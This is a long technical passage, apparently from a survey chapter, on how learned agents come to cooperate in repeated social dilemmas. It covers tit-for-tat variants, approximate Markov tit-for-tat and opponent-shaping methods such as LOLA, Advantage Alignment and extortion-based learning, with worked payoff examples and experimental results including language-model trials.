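A designer can also protect an agent by keeping its original payoffs and making its cooperation depend on what its partner does. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move, so a partner that always defects exploits it only once. A selfish partner also has a reason to cooperate with it, as long as later rounds matter enough.

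### How much the future must count

Suppose that after each round of the 5-3-1-0 game, the players continue with probability γ. A payoff due t rounds from now then counts for γᵗ times its full value, because the game may end first. A selfish player facing tit-for-tat could cooperate throughout and get 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. It could defect throughout and get 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Or it could defect in one round, cooperate in the next while tit-for-tat retaliates, and repeat, getting 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − γ²).

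| γ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.81 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 9 | 13.89 |

Against tit-for-tat, cooperating beats permanent defection once γ exceeds 1/2, but it beats alternating between defection and cooperation only once γ exceeds 2/3. Cooperation is therefore a best response if γ is at least 2/3, which means the game lasts at least three rounds on average. Milder punishments require players to care more about the future. Garrido-Merchán, who works through these cases, points out that Grim Trigger needs a γ of only 1/2. A player cannot end Grim Trigger's punishment by cooperating for a round, so alternating does not help.

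The game also needs an uncertain end. If both players know which round is last, neither loses anything later by defecting in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Lerer and Peysakhovich remark that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But Garrido-Merchán's figures show that tit-for-tat is a best response to itself at γ = 0.8. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates and one who plays tit-for-tat both cooperate in every round and earn 15, so both strategies are best responses. They differ only after an accidental defection, when tit-for-tat retaliates and starts a cycle worth 13.89, although forgiving the mistake would be worth 15.

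A long game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. According to the folk theorem in game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 in equilibrium, even one as lopsided as 4.3 and 1.01. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives conditions under which learning leads self-interested agents to cooperate if they value the future enough. But Lerer and Peysakhovich's simple learners mostly ended up defecting, so they built a conditional cooperator instead of relying on training to produce one.

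Current language models can play much like tit-for-tat when the moves are labeled. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), models played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against 240 well-known strategies and did about as well as the best of them. They tended to start by cooperating, retaliate against defection and forgive. In a game like Coins, however, no move is labeled "defect", so an agent has to work out whether its partner has defected before it can respond.

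### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich's solution, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts with two rounds of self-play. Training on team reward produces a cooperative policy, and training on each player's own reward produces a selfish one. The agent begins a game with the cooperative policy and then repeats the following steps:

1. It compares its partner's latest action with what the cooperative policy would have done in the partner's place. If they match, the partner has gained nothing by cheating.
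2. If they differ, the agent simulates many copies of the game from that point. Half start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The difference in the partner's average reward is its "debit" for that step.
3. The agent adds the debit to a running total, W. As long as W stays below a threshold, it keeps cooperating.
4. Once W passes the threshold, the agent runs more simulations to find how many steps of selfish play, k, would cost the partner more than α times W. The designer sets α above 1, so that cheating leads to a net loss.
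5. It plays the selfish policy for k steps, resets W to zero and returns to cooperation.

The debit is Q(s, a) − Q(s, aᶜ), where a is the action the partner took in state s, aᶜ is the cooperative action, and Q is the total reward the partner can expect if it takes a given action in that state and both players then cooperate.

The agent can tolerate a partner that cooperates in an unfamiliar way, because the debit measures what the partner gained. In Coins, a partner might reach its own coin by a different route from the one the cooperative policy would take. If that route gives the partner no advantage, the partner's debit is about zero.

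### A punishment in the 5-3-1-0 game

Suppose an agent uses a threshold of 3 and an α of 1.5, with no discounting. Its partner gets 5 instead of 3 by defecting, so each defection adds 2 to W.

| Round | Agent | Partner | Partner's payoff per round | W after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | Cooperates | Defects | 5 | 4, so punishment begins |
| 3 to 6 | Defects | Defects | 1 | 0 |
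| 7 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 0 |

After round 2, the punishment must reduce the partner's payoff by more than 1.5 × 4 = 6. Each punished round lowers it by 2, because the partner gets 1 instead of 3. Three rounds would lower it by exactly 6, so the agent defects for four. Over the first six rounds, the partner gets 14, whereas it would have got 18 by cooperating.

The agent gets 4 over the same six rounds. An agent that always defected would have got 6 against this partner, and one that always cooperated would have got nothing. If the partner never stops defecting, the cycle repeats and the agent averages 2/3 per round, because each new attempt at cooperation lowers its payoff. The threshold also lets the partner defect once without being punished, because a single debit of 2 is not enough to trigger punishment.

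### When the threat is sufficient

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the threat works if cooperation is valuable enough. Let d* be the most that a partner could gain in any state by departing once from the cooperative policy. With C for the cooperative policies, D for the selfish ones and player 2 as the partner, the theorem requires

V²(s, π₁ᶜ, π₂ᶜ) − V²(s, π₁ᴰ, π₂ᴰ) > d*/γ

in every state s. In words, the partner must lose more by moving from lasting cooperation to lasting selfish play than it could gain by cheating once. The gain is divided by γ because the punishment starts one step later. If the condition holds, a partner that knows everything about the agent does best by cooperating whenever the agent cooperates and playing selfishly only during punishments. Two players that begin by cooperating then continue forever.

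The proof relies on distant rewards counting for very little, so a long but finite punishment lowers a cheater's total reward almost as much as an endless one. Some finite k is therefore enough to make any one departure unprofitable. If no one departure is profitable, a longer plan of cheating can't be profitable either.

In the 5-3-1-0 game, d* is 2, and lasting cooperation yields 2/(1 − γ) more than lasting defection. The condition becomes γ > 1/2, the same as for Grim Trigger. A single round of punishment lowers the partner's payoff by 2, but because it comes a round later, it cannot outweigh an immediate gain of 2. Two rounds are enough if γ + γ² > 1, which means γ must be above about 0.62. Tit-for-tat can manage with one round because the partner must accept a payoff of 0 before tit-for-tat cooperates again, whereas approximate Markov tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after k steps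 whatever its partner did in the meantime.

The theorem assumes that the agent has exact policies and makes no errors of judgement. It also assumes that the partner has no better reply to a punishment than the selfish policy. If that is doubtful, Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest training another agent against the punisher to find out how much the partner could earn.

### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their agent with a learned version of Grim Trigger, which switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as its partner's action differs from the cooperative one.

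| Measure | Tit-for-tat, Coins | Grim Trigger, Coins | Tit-for-tat, Pong | Grim Trigger, Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with its own type | 63 | 2 | −2 | −7 |
| Safety against an own-reward agent | −16 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| What a partner gains by cooperating | 33 | −59 | 2.5 | −18 |

In Coins, the tit-for-tat agent cooperates with its own type almost as well as team-trained agents do, and it loses 16 points to a selfish partner, while a team-trained agent loses 58. It is also the only strategy in the comparison that lets its partner score more by cooperating than by defecting. Grim Trigger scores like an agent that always defects because it mistakes harmless differences between cooperative policies for defection.

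The Pong figures are less certain. The scores for individual pairings in the same paper imply that safety is −4 rather than −1, and that a partner's gain from cooperating is zero rather than 2.5. The same researchers later retested the same trained policies and measured −5.2 and 2.6. The agent still loses much less than a team-trained agent, which loses 18 points.

In Coins, an owner whose agent meets a tit-for-tat partner scores 63 with a tit-for-tat agent and 32 with an own-reward agent. Against an own-reward partner, the tit-for-tat agent scores −14 and the own-reward agent scores 2. If all partners are of these two types, tit-for-tat scores higher on average as long as fewer than about 66% of them are own-reward agents. But against a team-trained partner, which never retaliates, an own-reward agent scores 109 and a tit-for-tat agent only 69. So an owner has a selfish reason to deploy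 tit-for-tat only if enough other agents would punish defection.

Selfish learners can learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat partner, as one did in Coins when its partner's policy was fixed. That partner also earned more than a fixed selfish partner did in the same experiment. An owner who expects their agent to face learners can therefore benefit from tit-for-tat without caring about the learners' payoffs. In Pong, a learner would have needed to give more weight to distant rewards to learn that cheating reduced its later rewards, but doing so made training unstable.

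The method takes a lot of computation because the agent may have to simulate many games at every step. It could learn to predict debits instead, but small errors would accumulate over a long game. The predictions are also least reliable after a partner defects, which is when the agent most needs them. In Coins, for example, cooperative policies never take the partner's coins, so the training games contain no examples of what happens after a theft. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a stage of training with selfish and random moves to get usable predictions, and these still worked less well than simulation.

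### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

An agent cannot calculate debits if it does not see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, propose a simpler rule that uses only the agent's own past rewards. The agent again learns a cooperative and a selfish policy. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above a threshold,

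(1 − α) × (its average when both cooperate) + α × (its average when only it cooperates),

and plays selfishly otherwise. Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is.

In the 5-3-1-0 game, these averages are 3 and 0, so an α of 0.2 gives a threshold of 2.4. Suppose the partner cooperates for ten rounds and then starts to defect. After three defections, the agent has 30 points from 13 rounds, an average of 2.31, and begins to defect too. If the partner then cooperates for one round, the agent gets 5, its average rises to 2.5 and it cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call cooperating to make up for past defections "giving flowers to apologize".

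They prove two long-run guarantees. If the partner follows the cooperative policy, both players end up with the average payoffs of mutual cooperation. If the partner keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner's average ends up no higher than under mutual defection. The proof requires each pair of policies to have a long-run average reward that doesn't depend on how the game started.

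A careful partner can still take advantage of the leniency. If it defects in just under one round in five, the agent's average stays slightly above 2.4 while the partner averages nearly 3.4. A history of cooperation also slows the agent's response. After 100 cooperative rounds, a partner could defect about 25 times before the agent's average fell to the threshold.

The researchers tested the rule in Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish appear on each side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means letting young fish go. Agents using the rule cooperated with cooperators and soon stopped letting defectors exploit them. The researchers set the threshold for these finite games by simulating full games with the learned policies, and they allowed for the bad luck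 that even two cooperators can have.

They also compared the rule with approximate Markov tit-for-tat in the usual Pong game and in a riskier version. In the usual game, a player loses 2 points whenever the opponent scores. In risky Pong, the player instead has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points, so the average loss is the same.

| Game | Strategy | Score with its own type | Safety | What a partner gains by cooperating |
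|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Own rewards only | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong | Tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Own rewards only | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | Tit-for-tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

The simple rule does at least as well as tit-for-tat in ordinary Pong, but defectors exploit it in risky Pong. There, an opponent may score several times before the agent happens to lose any points, and the games ended after 1,000 steps, too soon for luck to even out. Tit-for-tat reacts to an action's expected harm, so it does not have to wait for the harm to occur.

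An agent that watches only rewards can also punish the wrong partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the example of a person who divides money by rolling one of two dice, only one of which usually gives an even split. An agent that looks only at the result would blame someone who chose the fair die but had bad luck, and excuse someone who chose the unfair die but had good luck. In experiments, people also react more to the roll than to the choice of die. An agent could likewise blame its partner for a poor season that hurts them both. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that it could compare the two players' rewards instead, but this requires information that the simple rule was meant to do without.

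### The role of team reward

Both methods still use team reward. To tell whether its partner has cheated, an agent must know what cooperation would have looked like, which it learns by training on the sum of the players' payoffs. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the agent also assumes cooperative play when it simulates the consequences of an action. It then uses the original payoffs to calculate how much its partner gained and how much the partner will lose from punishment.

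Owners do not have to agree to share reward for this to work. Each can privately train its agent on team reward and deploy it with a selfish policy to fall back on. But during training, the designer still needs to know the partner's payoffs, or at least have a good model of them. Tit-for-tat also requires them during the game, but the rule based on the agent's own rewards does not. If training on team reward fails to find good cooperative behaviour, neither method gives the agent a sound standard for judging its partner.

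### Mistakes and forgiveness

Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round, while the first copies its partner's earlier cooperation. They then take turns exploiting each other, and their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.5 per round until another mistake occurs. If both make occasional random mistakes in a very long game, they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25, however rare the mistakes are. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reports a similar result for whole populations. Among strategies that respond to the last move without randomness, even a tiny error rate removes the advantage that repetition gives to cooperation.

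One remedy, generous tit-for-tat, sometimes forgives a defection at random. In a very long 5-3-1-0 game, a partner that cheats once gains 2 points but loses 3 in the next round if the player retaliates. If the player forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3(1 − g), which exceeds the gain as long as g is below 1/3. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) likewise finds that forgiveness is essential when players make mistakes, but that others can exploit it if cooperation is not valuable enough. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes an alternative without randomness that corrects mistakes and still prevents repeated exploitation.

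Learned agents face the same choice when they set their thresholds. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs some tolerance because its policies and simulations are imperfect. Raising the threshold for W makes false alarms rarer but lets a partner cheat more before punishment begins. Raising α deters cheating more strongly but makes each false alarm more harmful. Garrido-Merchán notes that when players see each other's moves only imperfectly, any rule that punishes defectors will sometimes punish an innocent partner.

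### Groups of more than two

In a group, an agent may be unable to help or punish the one that helped it. *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a game where four agents collect coloured coins in separate rooms. When any agent collects a coin, the agent of that colour gets 2 points. An agent that collects a coin of another colour loses 1 point, which is less than the other agent gains.

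The researchers can arrange the coins so that the four agents form two pairs whose members can help each other, or a circle in which A can help only B, B only C, C only D, and D only A. Ordinary tit-for-tat works in the pairs but not in the circle, because B cannot return A's help. Le Gléau and colleagues' version keeps a map of who can help whom and who has been helping, and looks for complete circles of cooperation. The table gives the group's total reward per 100 steps.

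| Strategy | In pairs | In a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary tit-for-tat | 64.1 | 5.8 |
| Tit-for-tat with a map | 67.1 | 65.3 |
| Always cooperate | 67.8 | 67.8 |

The map is hard to infer from observation. In another test in the circle, the agents were either given the correct map or had to infer it from the others' actions. With the correct map, they lost nothing to defectors compared with selfish agents. When they had to infer it, the group still earned 57.9, but an agent surrounded by defectors lost 14.1, almost as much as one that always cooperated. The amount of training also grows quickly, because the designer needs a separate policy for every set of agents that an agent might want to help, and each additional agent doubles the number of sets.

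With a public good such as the river in Clean Up, an agent that stops cleaning to punish a free-rider also reduces the harvest of everyone who has been cleaning.

### Owners who disagree about what is fair

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies divide the total payoff the same way. They acknowledge that people also care about how the gains are divided, and that a designer could train the cooperative policy on a different objective. But two owners may then choose different objectives.

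*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* illustrates this with a repeated game in which Row and Column each choose Bach or Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If their choices differ, both get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, 5 rather than 4, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Tossing a coin to decide between the two gives Row an expected payoff of 3 and Column 1.5. The product of these payoffs is 4.5, higher than the 4 that either fixed choice gives. Each of these three solutions follows from a reasonable principle of fairness.

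If Row's owner trains for the highest total and Column's owner trains for equality, Row keeps choosing Bach, Column keeps choosing Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Tit-for-tat does not help. Neither agent gains by mismatching, so neither detects a defection. Even if they did, they would not learn from punishment which concert to choose.

In other games, an agent can mistake a different idea of fairness for cheating. The researchers built a version of Coins with two coins on the board at a time. Both players must move onto one coin together to collect it, which produces the highest total reward but benefits one player more. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the other. An owner who cares about equality would let the disadvantaged player take some of these single-player coins without retaliation, but a tit-for-tat agent trained on the total reward punishes this as defection.

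Agents paired with partners from separate training runs usually cooperated in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In the two games with unequal payoffs, they did slightly worse than with their training partners if both agents followed the same standard of fairness, and much worse if their standards differed.

Their remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable principles. The agent first checks whether its partner is following another principle on its list. If so, the agent chooses again at random from that list. It punishes only behaviour that no principle on the list can explain. These agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no principles in common.

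However, a flexible agent can lose out to a stubborn one. Suppose each owner in the concert game can accept both concerts or insist on the one it prefers. Two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, which gives the following averages once they settle.

| Row's owner | Column's owner | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | Flexible | 3 | 1.5 |
| Flexible | Insists on Stravinsky | 2 | 2 |
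| Insists on Bach | Flexible | 4 | 1 |
| Insists on Bach | Insists on Stravinsky | 0 | 0 |

Owners who disagree about fairness are in a game of Chicken, in which both get nothing if neither gives way. Retaliation can make cheating unprofitable once the agents agree on what counts as cheating, but the owners first have to settle which of them will give way.

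## Learning to reciprocate through opponent shaping

Lerer and Peysakhovich programmed their agent to punish defection and then forgive. Agents can also learn to reciprocate through opponent shaping, in which an agent, as it learns, takes into account how its behaviour changes what its co-player learns.

### Why own-reward learners end up defecting

Suppose two agents play a very long 5-3-1-0 game. Agent 1 cooperates with probability x if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, and with probability z if agent 2 defected. Agent 2 has no memory and cooperates with probability y. All three probabilities start at 1/2, and each agent adjusts its own to raise its average payoff.

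Agent 1 treats y as fixed, so it sees no future benefit from cooperating. It expects to earn 1 + y less each time it cooperates than if it defected, so it lowers both x and z. Agent 2 would have a reason to cooperate if agent 1 responded strongly enough to its moves. At the start, this would require x to exceed z by more than 3/7, but the two are equal, so agent 2 also learns to defect. Even if a gap between x and z opens later, agent 1 keeps lowering x until agent 2 no longer has a reason to cooperate.

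In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that agents trained on their own reward also learned to defect when both could remember the last round. An agent received 0 for defecting alone, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating alone. Over 50 training runs, these agents averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection.

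### LOLA and the partner's next learning step

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, adjusts an agent's policy to earn more after its partner has taken one more learning step. In the example, that step changes y by η · ∂V²/∂y, where η is agent 2's learning rate. Agent 1 therefore changes x in the direction

∂V¹/∂x + η · (∂V¹/∂y) · (∂²V²/∂x∂y).

The first term is ordinary learning from agent 1's own reward. In the second, ∂V¹/∂y is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2 cooperates more, and ∂²V²/∂x∂y is how much a higher x strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate.

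Ordinary learning initially pushes both x and z down at a rate of 0.75. Agent 1 gains 3.5 per unit increase in y. Raising x strengthens agent 2's incentive to cooperate by 3 per unit, while raising z weakens it by 4. The second term therefore adds 10.5η to the push on x and subtracts 14η from the push on z. If η is 0.1, the totals are +0.3 for x and −2.15 for z. Agent 1 becomes more cooperative after cooperation and much less cooperative after defection, so it moves towards tit-for-tat without being programmed to.

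In Foerster and colleagues' runs, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81% probability and received an average payoff of −1.06. The researchers also paired LOLA agents with own-reward learners. The table shows the average payoff of the agent in each row.

| Agent | Own-reward partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Own-reward | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A LOLA agent earns more reward than an own-reward learner whether its partner uses LOLA or own-reward learning, so an owner has a selfish reason to choose LOLA. Foerster and colleagues caution that an adversary searching more broadly for weaknesses might still exploit a LOLA agent.

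In its basic form, LOLA also needs each agent to have access to the other's parameters, the numbers that define its policy. With this access, two agents in Coins took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour, they did so only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA's computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

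LOLA also assumes that the partner learns from its own reward without trying to shape other agents, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant" because each assumes that it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped.

### The Advantage Alignment update

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found a simpler way to shape a partner, using advantages. A player's advantage in a round is how much better the moves turned out for it than it could have expected on average, counting later rewards. Many learning algorithms make an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

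Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the two agents' advantages in round t. Own-reward training adjusts agent 1's action according to A₁(t), and team reward uses A₁(t) + A₂(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …],

where γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done so far, with recent rounds counting most. Team reward always gives the partner's advantage a weight of 1, but here the weight can be positive or negative.

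If agent 1 has done well, the sum is positive, and the extra term makes actions that help the partner more likely and actions that harm it less likely. If agent 1 has done badly, the sum is negative and both effects reverse.

Duque and colleagues derive this by assuming that the partner learns to increase its own payoff and takes an action more often the more that action is worth to it. Agent 1 can therefore influence the partner by changing what the partner's actions lead to. If the partner's earlier actions were good for agent 1, agent 1 benefits from making those actions increase the partner's payoff too.

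Suppose two agents are in the second round of a 5-3-1-0 game and both still cooperate at random half the time. Each expects 2.25 per round, so its advantage is its payoff minus 2.25. If agent 1 cooperates, it gets 1.5 on average and its partner gets 4, so their advantages are −0.75 and 1.75. With β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the extra term is 0.9 × 1.75 × 0.9 times agent 1's advantage in the first round.

| First round (agent 1, agent 2) | Agent 1's advantage then | Extra term for cooperating now | Total for cooperating now |
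|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.75 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
| Cooperate, defect | −2.25 | −3.19 | −3.94 |
| Defect, cooperate | 2.75 | 3.90 | 3.15 |
| Defect, defect | −1.25 | −1.77 | −2.52 |

Agent 1 learns tit-for-tat, cooperating if its partner cooperated and defecting if its partner defected. Duque and colleagues' trained agents also behaved much like tit-for-tat. But what agent 1 learns depends on the strength of the shaping. With β = 0.5, the total after mutual cooperation would be −0.22, and agent 1 would at first learn to defect even against a cooperative partner.

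Duque and colleagues prove that the extra term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from one. Mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so if two agents already defect in every round, the method does not push them to start cooperating.

The researchers also tested Advantage Alignment in Commons Harvest, with five copies of an agent and two outsiders that over-harvested. On a scale where an agent that moves at random scores 0, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 1.63, compared with 0.94 for agents trained on their own reward and 0.39 for agents trained on the team's reward. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

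### Results with language models

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to their 7-billion-parameter model and trained it to play Trust-and-Split, the coin-splitting game. The model played about half of its training games against earlier versions of itself. To estimate advantages, the researchers compared games with the same random deals, so that they would not mistake a lucky hand for a good move. The table shows average scores over eight training runs.

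| Partner | Advantage Alignment agent's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own type | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Own-reward agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Team-trained agent | 44.9 | 37.1 |

An own-reward agent scores 27.5 when paired with another own-reward agent. With the same type of partner, the Advantage Alignment agent scores only 1.3 less, while a team-trained agent scores 10 less. The Advantage Alignment agent also gives its partners a reason to cooperate, since a team-trained partner scores 7.1 more with it than an own-reward partner does.

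An agent trained with Advantage Alignment scores 11.6 more than one trained on its own reward when its partner uses Advantage Alignment, and 1.3 less when its partner is an own-reward agent. If all partners are of these two types, these scores suggest that a selfish owner should choose Advantage Alignment as long as fewer than about 90% of them are own-reward agents, since it then scores higher on average.

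Piche and colleagues then trained a new own-reward learner against fixed Advantage Alignment agents. It learned to cooperate, whereas a similar learner had found a way to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers also tried instructing an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split or the simpler splitting game.

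Training was unreliable, though. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5 with their own type, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model from a different family, without adjusting the training settings. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps, and the model's outputs became malformed. Better settings might have prevented this, but the method has so far worked only on Qwen-2.5 models.

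Advantage Alignment agents also exploit unconditional cooperators, with whom tit-for-tat would have cooperated fully. In the simpler splitting game, an Advantage Alignment agent paired with a cooperator scored 134 to the cooperator's 102.7, whereas two such agents paired with each other scored only 109.8 each.

Independent evidence is limited because Duque and two of his co-authors also worked on the language-model experiments. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to include the original small-network version in a tournament of shaping methods, but left it out because it failed their reproduction checks.

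### Reciprocators and their running balance

*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) gets agents to reciprocate by adding a bonus to their reward. Each of these agents, called Reciprocators, keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped it minus how much it has helped its partner, with harm counted as negative help. Its bonus for an action is the current balance multiplied by the action's influence on the partner, so a positive balance rewards helping the partner and a negative one rewards harming it.

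A move's influence is what the other player can expect after that move minus what it could expect on average from the mover's usual behaviour. Suppose both players cooperate half the time and only the current round counts. If the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects, the Reciprocator gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, so the partner's influence on it is −1.5. The partner gets 5 instead of an average of 3, so the Reciprocator's influence is +2. The balance is −1.5 − 2 = −3.5.

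In the next round, the Reciprocator gets a bonus for defecting. If its partner cooperates in that round, the partner's influence is +2 and the Reciprocator's is −1.5, which raises the balance by 3.5 and returns it to zero. The Reciprocator then no longer gets a bonus for harming its partner.

A Reciprocator records the harm a partner did to it, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent records what the partner gained by cheating. A Reciprocator therefore has no reason to punish a partner whose gain did not harm it. The method uses ordinary reinforcement learning and does not need the partner's parameters, but it assumes that every agent can see the others' rewards. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, Reciprocators came first in Chicken but last in the Stag Hunt and Coins, though the researchers were unsure that they had reproduced the Coins version properly.

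### Extortion as a route to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats a series of games as one long episode. The partner updates its policy between games. The agent remembers earlier games, and training credits its actions with the rewards it receives in later ones. The agent can therefore learn how its behaviour changes the partner's, without access to the partner's parameters or learning rule.

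These agents learned to extort own-reward learners. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation profitable for the partner but keeps most of the gain. For example, an agent in the 5-3-1-0 game could cooperate 60% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The partner then gets 1 per round by always defecting and 1.8 by always cooperating, and each increase in its cooperation raises its payoff. If the partner learns to cooperate fully, the extortionate agent gets 3.8 per round.

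Two agents with this strategy would soon defect permanently, because neither cooperates after a defection. But each also gives the other an incentive to cooperate more. When Meulemans and colleagues trained two extortionate agents together, both became cooperative.

The agents needed to train with both own-reward learners and other shapers. They learned from the own-reward learners that their behaviour could change a partner's, and they got little reward from trying to extort other shapers. Groups made up only of shapers kept defecting against each other. Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain LOLA as well. LOLA agents that look only a few learning steps ahead cooperate, but those that look many steps ahead try to extort each other and get little reward.

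In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without any special shaping method. They trained each agent on its own reward in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. Nobody told it which kind of partner it faced, so it had to work this out from the partner's moves and adapt during the game. Adapting in this way, without any change to the agent's parameters, is called in-context learning.

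Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the simple strategies or told each agent whom it was facing, the agents learned to defect. Weis and colleagues give the same explanation as Meulemans and colleagues. An agent that adapts during a game can be extorted, so other learners learn to extort it, and when two agents try to extort each other, both become more cooperative.

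Piche and colleagues found that own-reward training makes language models greedy, which may seem to conflict with this result, but their models trained against copies of themselves. Adding earlier versions of the models as partners did not help unless the researchers also used the Advantage Alignment term, perhaps because earlier versions are less varied than random strategies. Weis and colleagues expect their approach to suit large language models, which already learn in context, but they tested it only with small networks in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

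### How much extortion harms simpler learners

Extortion does not always leave its target worse off. In Foerster and colleagues' experiment, an own-reward learner received a reward of −1.54 when paired with a LOLA agent and −1.99 when paired with another own-reward learner. In a two-player version of Clean Up, Meulemans and colleagues' agents got own-reward learners to do more of the cleaning, but those learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other shaping methods.

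Lee and colleagues' results are more worrying. Their method, DUOS, trains a network to decide how an agent should change its policy after each 20-round match. In the 5-3-1-0 game, an own-reward learner facing DUOS ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in 16.4%. These rates imply that DUOS earned about 4.4 per round and the learner at most about 0.63, less than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

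DUOS achieved this by changing its policy as the learner adapted. When Lee and colleagues froze its policy after the first match, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. An owner could give an agent some protection from this kind of manipulation by fixing its parameters after deployment. But Weis and colleagues trained agents to extort a partner with fixed parameters, which was possible because the partner still adapted during each game. Language models that adjust to what a partner says or does may have the same weakness.

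Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds. But whenever DUOS trained against itself, Lee and colleagues gave both copies the mean of their payoffs, which is team reward. Their cooperation may therefore come as much from team reward as from shaping, so it doesn't show that extortion is a problem only for simpler agents. Even if capable shapers do learn to cooperate with one another, an owner who can afford only a simple learner is still exposed to extortion.

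### Shaping in larger groups

Most of these experiments involve two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for any number of agents. Its extra term multiplies the sum of the other agents' advantages by the agent's own past success, so every co-player gets the same weight. If one of six co-players defects and worsens the agent's recent results, the term favours harming all six, though the agent could still learn to tell them apart by their behaviour.

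Reputation may work better in groups, because it lets agents treat each co-player according to its record. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes agents that judge others from direct experience and gossip. These agents cooperated more successfully than those using LOLA or another shaping method in a ten-agent game where players can donate to one another.

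### What training requires from other owners

Supporters of opponent shaping can argue that it avoids the ownership objection to team reward, because each owner can choose a shaping method without the others' consent and the agent still serves its own owner. However, several of the methods use information that a rival would not normally share.

| Method | Information about co-players used in training |
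|---|---|
| LOLA | Payoffs, and either parameters or a model fitted to behaviour |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantages, calculated from payoffs |
| Reciprocators | Moves and payoffs |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | Observed behaviour over many games |
| In-context adaptation | Observed behaviour of varied partners |
| DUOS | Moves, and payoffs when training against itself |

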